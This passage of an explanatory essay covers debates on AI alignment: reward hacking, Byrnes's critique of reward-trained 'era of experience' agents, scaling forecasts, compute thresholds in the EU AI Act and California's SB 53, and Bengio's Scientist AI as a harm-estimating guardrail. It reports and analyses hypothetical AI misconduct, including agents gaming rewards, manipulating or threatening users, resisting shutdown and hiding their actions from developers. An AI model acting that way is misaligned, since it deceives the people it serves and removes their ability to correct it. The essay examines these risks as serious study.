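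An agent cheats to get a better result on its current task, whereas a takeover would require a system to plan across many tasks and stay hidden from people for much longer. Qi's team looked for concern with reward beyond the current task and did not find it. The cheating is good evidence that laboratories don't fully control what their systems aim at, but much weaker evidence of how ambitious those aims will become. Christiano accepts that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but doubts that these fixes will still work on systems far more intelligent than the people checking them.

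### The alignment problem in the "era of experience"

The argument about reward matters most for companies such as David Silver's, which plan to train agents using reward, with little or no human data. In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", Silver and Sutton proposed keeping such agents useful by having a neural network combine measurements from the world into a reward that suits the user's goal. If the user wants to get fitter, for example, the reward might depend on their heart rate, sleep and number of steps. The user would also say how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the reward accordingly.

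Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that agents of this kind could become extremely capable, but he expects the plan for controlling them to fail. An agent rewarded for the user's step count could raise it by attaching the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker. A much more powerful agent could force the user to exercise and prevent anyone from switching the agent off. If the reward depends on the user's satisfaction, the agent could threaten or manipulate the user into reporting satisfaction. Silver and Sutton's network can choose among many combinations of measurements, but Byrnes thinks every combination would be dangerous.

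Developers deal with such problems today by switching the system off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects this to keep working until an agent can plan well enough to anticipate being corrected. Such an agent could hide what it is doing until its developers can no longer correct it. He adds that today's language models are misleadingly reassuring, because they get much of their behaviour from imitating people, most of whom care about others. An agent that learned only from its own experience could understand people well without caring about them.

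Byrnes challenges anyone to write down a reward that would make an agent support human well-being, and promises to explain how the agent could cheat. The challenge is effective against particular proposals, but it can't show that no safe reward exists, because one that nobody has proposed yet might work. Byrnes thinks there probably is a solution, but he criticizes Silver and Sutton for not having found it even though they expect to build the agents.

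### From a curve to a date

Belief in scale affects the debate mainly by making the danger seem closer. If known methods plus more computation will produce general intelligence, and we know how fast computation is growing, we can estimate when general intelligence will arrive. The date matters because it limits how long researchers have to solve alignment.

Such an estimate needs the recipe reading and is still rough. When Mlodozeniec and Frei fitted scaling laws in different ways, their estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss varied by a factor of between 14 and 146. If computation grows 3.75-fold a year, as Genewein and colleagues' figures imply, that is a difference of between two and almost four years. Forecasters would still have to guess what loss general intelligence requires.

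In a November 2026 interview, Christiano said there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow down, and he put the risk of a takeover within a year at roughly 10% (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026). He expects AI to speed up AI research, so his forecast doesn't rest on scale alone. He wants laboratories to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft.

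At the growth rates Genewein and colleagues give, effective compute grows tenfold in about 11 months when better algorithms are included, but would take about 21 months if algorithms stopped improving. On these figures, a pause in algorithmic research would slow progress by nearly half while laboratories kept adding chips. Anyone who credits scale with almost all progress would expect such a pause to achieve less and would prefer to limit chips.

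Nobody knows when a missing idea will turn up, so people who doubt that scale is enough can't conclude from this that there is plenty of time, though they often do. If general intelligence needed just one more idea, and researchers had a 10% chance of finding it each year, they would have a 41% chance of finding it within five years. Byrnes doubts that language models will lead to the most powerful AI, and this makes him more worried, because he thinks that what replaces them will be harder to align.

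### Ten trillion trillion operations

Lawmakers have also used scale to set thresholds for regulation. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, or ten trillion trillion. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets the threshold for a "frontier model" ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

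Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, needed about 5.9 × 10^23 operations. That is a seventeenth of the European threshold and less than a hundredth of the Californian one.

Both laws now have some force. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The amended Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. California still doesn't require outside audits, and a US Department of Justice task force is targeting the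 state's AI laws (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier models (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

A fixed computation threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 10^25 in two years and about 10^24 in four. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover the same abilities. Gundlach's team found that the largest gains from better algorithms appear only at large scale, so the threshold may weaken more slowly for small models. Meanwhile, as developers use more computation, more models exceed the threshold, so it can cover too many models and still miss some capable ones.

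DeepSeek's R1-Zero shows how capable a model can be while staying below the European compute threshold. Pretraining its underlying network on 14.8 trillion tokens took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold, because the network uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token. Reward training added very little to that total but produced the model's large gain on the AIME.

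A count of training computation can miss the computation used at run time. A model that rarely solves a problem on its first attempt may well solve it at least once in 128 attempts. If a program can check the answers, anyone willing to pay 128 times as much per problem gets a far more capable system with no extra training computation. The extra cost limits how many people can use a model this way, but it may not deter a government or a criminal group with one valuable target.

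These are reasons to revise the thresholds, but they don't show that the thresholds were a mistake. A threshold can be useful even if scale isn't enough to produce dangerous abilities, as long as training computation is a reasonable guide to which models deserve a closer look. Developers can also estimate training computation before training begins, when there is no model to test. The AI Act also lets the Commission designate a model below its threshold on other grounds, such as the model's abilities or number of users.

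### A machine that only predicts

The claim that predicting well is enough for intelligence has encouraged the hope that people might get expert advice from a machine that has no goals and therefore no reason to resist them.

In 2025 the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors proposed a "Scientist AI" of this kind. One part would form theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. It would learn from human text without simply imitating it. For example, it would treat a sentence on a website as evidence that somebody wrote it, whether or not it is true. The system could help with research. It could also act as a guardrail for an ordinary AI agent by estimating the chance that each proposed action would cause harm and blocking any action for which that chance exceeds a limit.

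The guard would have to be extremely accurate. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and the guard allows any action with less than a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster. The allowed actions could cause a disaster every ten days on average. To reduce that to one disaster every thousand years, the limit would have to be about three in a billion. Ordinary training does very little to correct errors in such low probabilities, because a predictor that mistakes a one-in-a-million danger for a one-in-a-billion danger adds less than 0.00001 bits to its average loss. The guard would therefore need good theories about causes, as Bengio's proposal intends, and not just a good average score.

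The main objection to predictors in general is that predicting an agent may reproduce one. If Sutskever is right about what prediction requires, the better a model predicts people, the closer it comes to containing a working copy of a person who lies, bargains or plans a robbery. Byrnes explains that this matters for language models in particular because, in pretraining, learning that a certain word comes next is the same as learning to output it. A person, by contrast, can watch someone join a queue for ice cream and learn what that person wants without wanting to join the queue. When a language model predicts what a schemer would write, the prediction is itself a piece of scheming, which a simple program could carry out.

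Imitation can also be reassuring. Byrnes thinks the apparent kindness of 2025's language models was some evidence of real good behaviour, because they had inherited it from people. A Scientist AI would avoid most of the danger of imitation by estimating whether a statement is true instead of continuing a text, but it would lose this kindness.

Even a system that only answers questions can affect what it predicts. If many people trust its forecast that a bank will fail, they will withdraw their money and the bank may fail. This effect doesn't lower the loss of a predictor trained only on old records. But a predictor that keeps training on the results of its published forecasts would get a lower loss by choosing forecasts that make themselves true, and it could learn to do so without anyone giving it a goal.

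The leading systems now do more than predict, and the growing grader gap in o3 suggests that later training on reward changes what a model responds to. Evidence that earlier models were harmless predictors is therefore a weak reason to trust their successors.

### Possible machines and planned ones

Many arguments about safety are sound on the in-principle reading but reach conclusions that need the recipe reading.

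| Conclusion | What it needs |
|---|---|
| A very capable machine could have a terrible goal | The in-principle reading |
| Present methods will soon produce such a machine | The recipe reading, and a reason to expect the terrible goal |
| Some predictor could give expert advice without wanting anything | The in-principle reading |
| A laboratory can rely on a predictor to guard its agents | The recipe reading, and evidence that the guard is accurate |
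| The law should look first at the models with the most training | Only a good correlation between computation and ability |

People worried about AI risk use AIXI, an ideal agent that nobody can build, as an example. Turner accepts that AIXI would kill everyone and then give itself reward forever. He considers this irrelevant in practice, because he knows of no real training method that gets closer to AIXI as it improves. Going straight from AIXI to a warning about next year's models skips a step that Højmark's and Qi's teams are trying to supply.

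Silver takes the optimistic side in a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes. He discusses a well-known thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips covers the world with them. He says that if a system's "overall goal is to support human well-being" and it receives people's signals of distress, it will change course as soon as the paperclips upset them. That is true almost by definition of a system with this goal. Silver then moves to a claim about what engineers can build, suggesting that versions of the approach could solve some existing alignment problems and perhaps be safer than today's methods. This claim needs evidence that training on such signals gives a system that goal, rather than teaching it to control the signals. Silver does say that an enormous amount of research remains.

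Sutton also tells people who feel threatened by future AIs that "they don't even exist yet." That objection would apply to his own predictions too, because the agents that he and Silver expect to become superhuman don't exist yet either. Byrnes notes that Sutton readily reasons about those agents from their algorithms. Sutton could still hold that nobody knows enough about such machines to predict how they will behave, but then he should be less confident about what they will be able to do.
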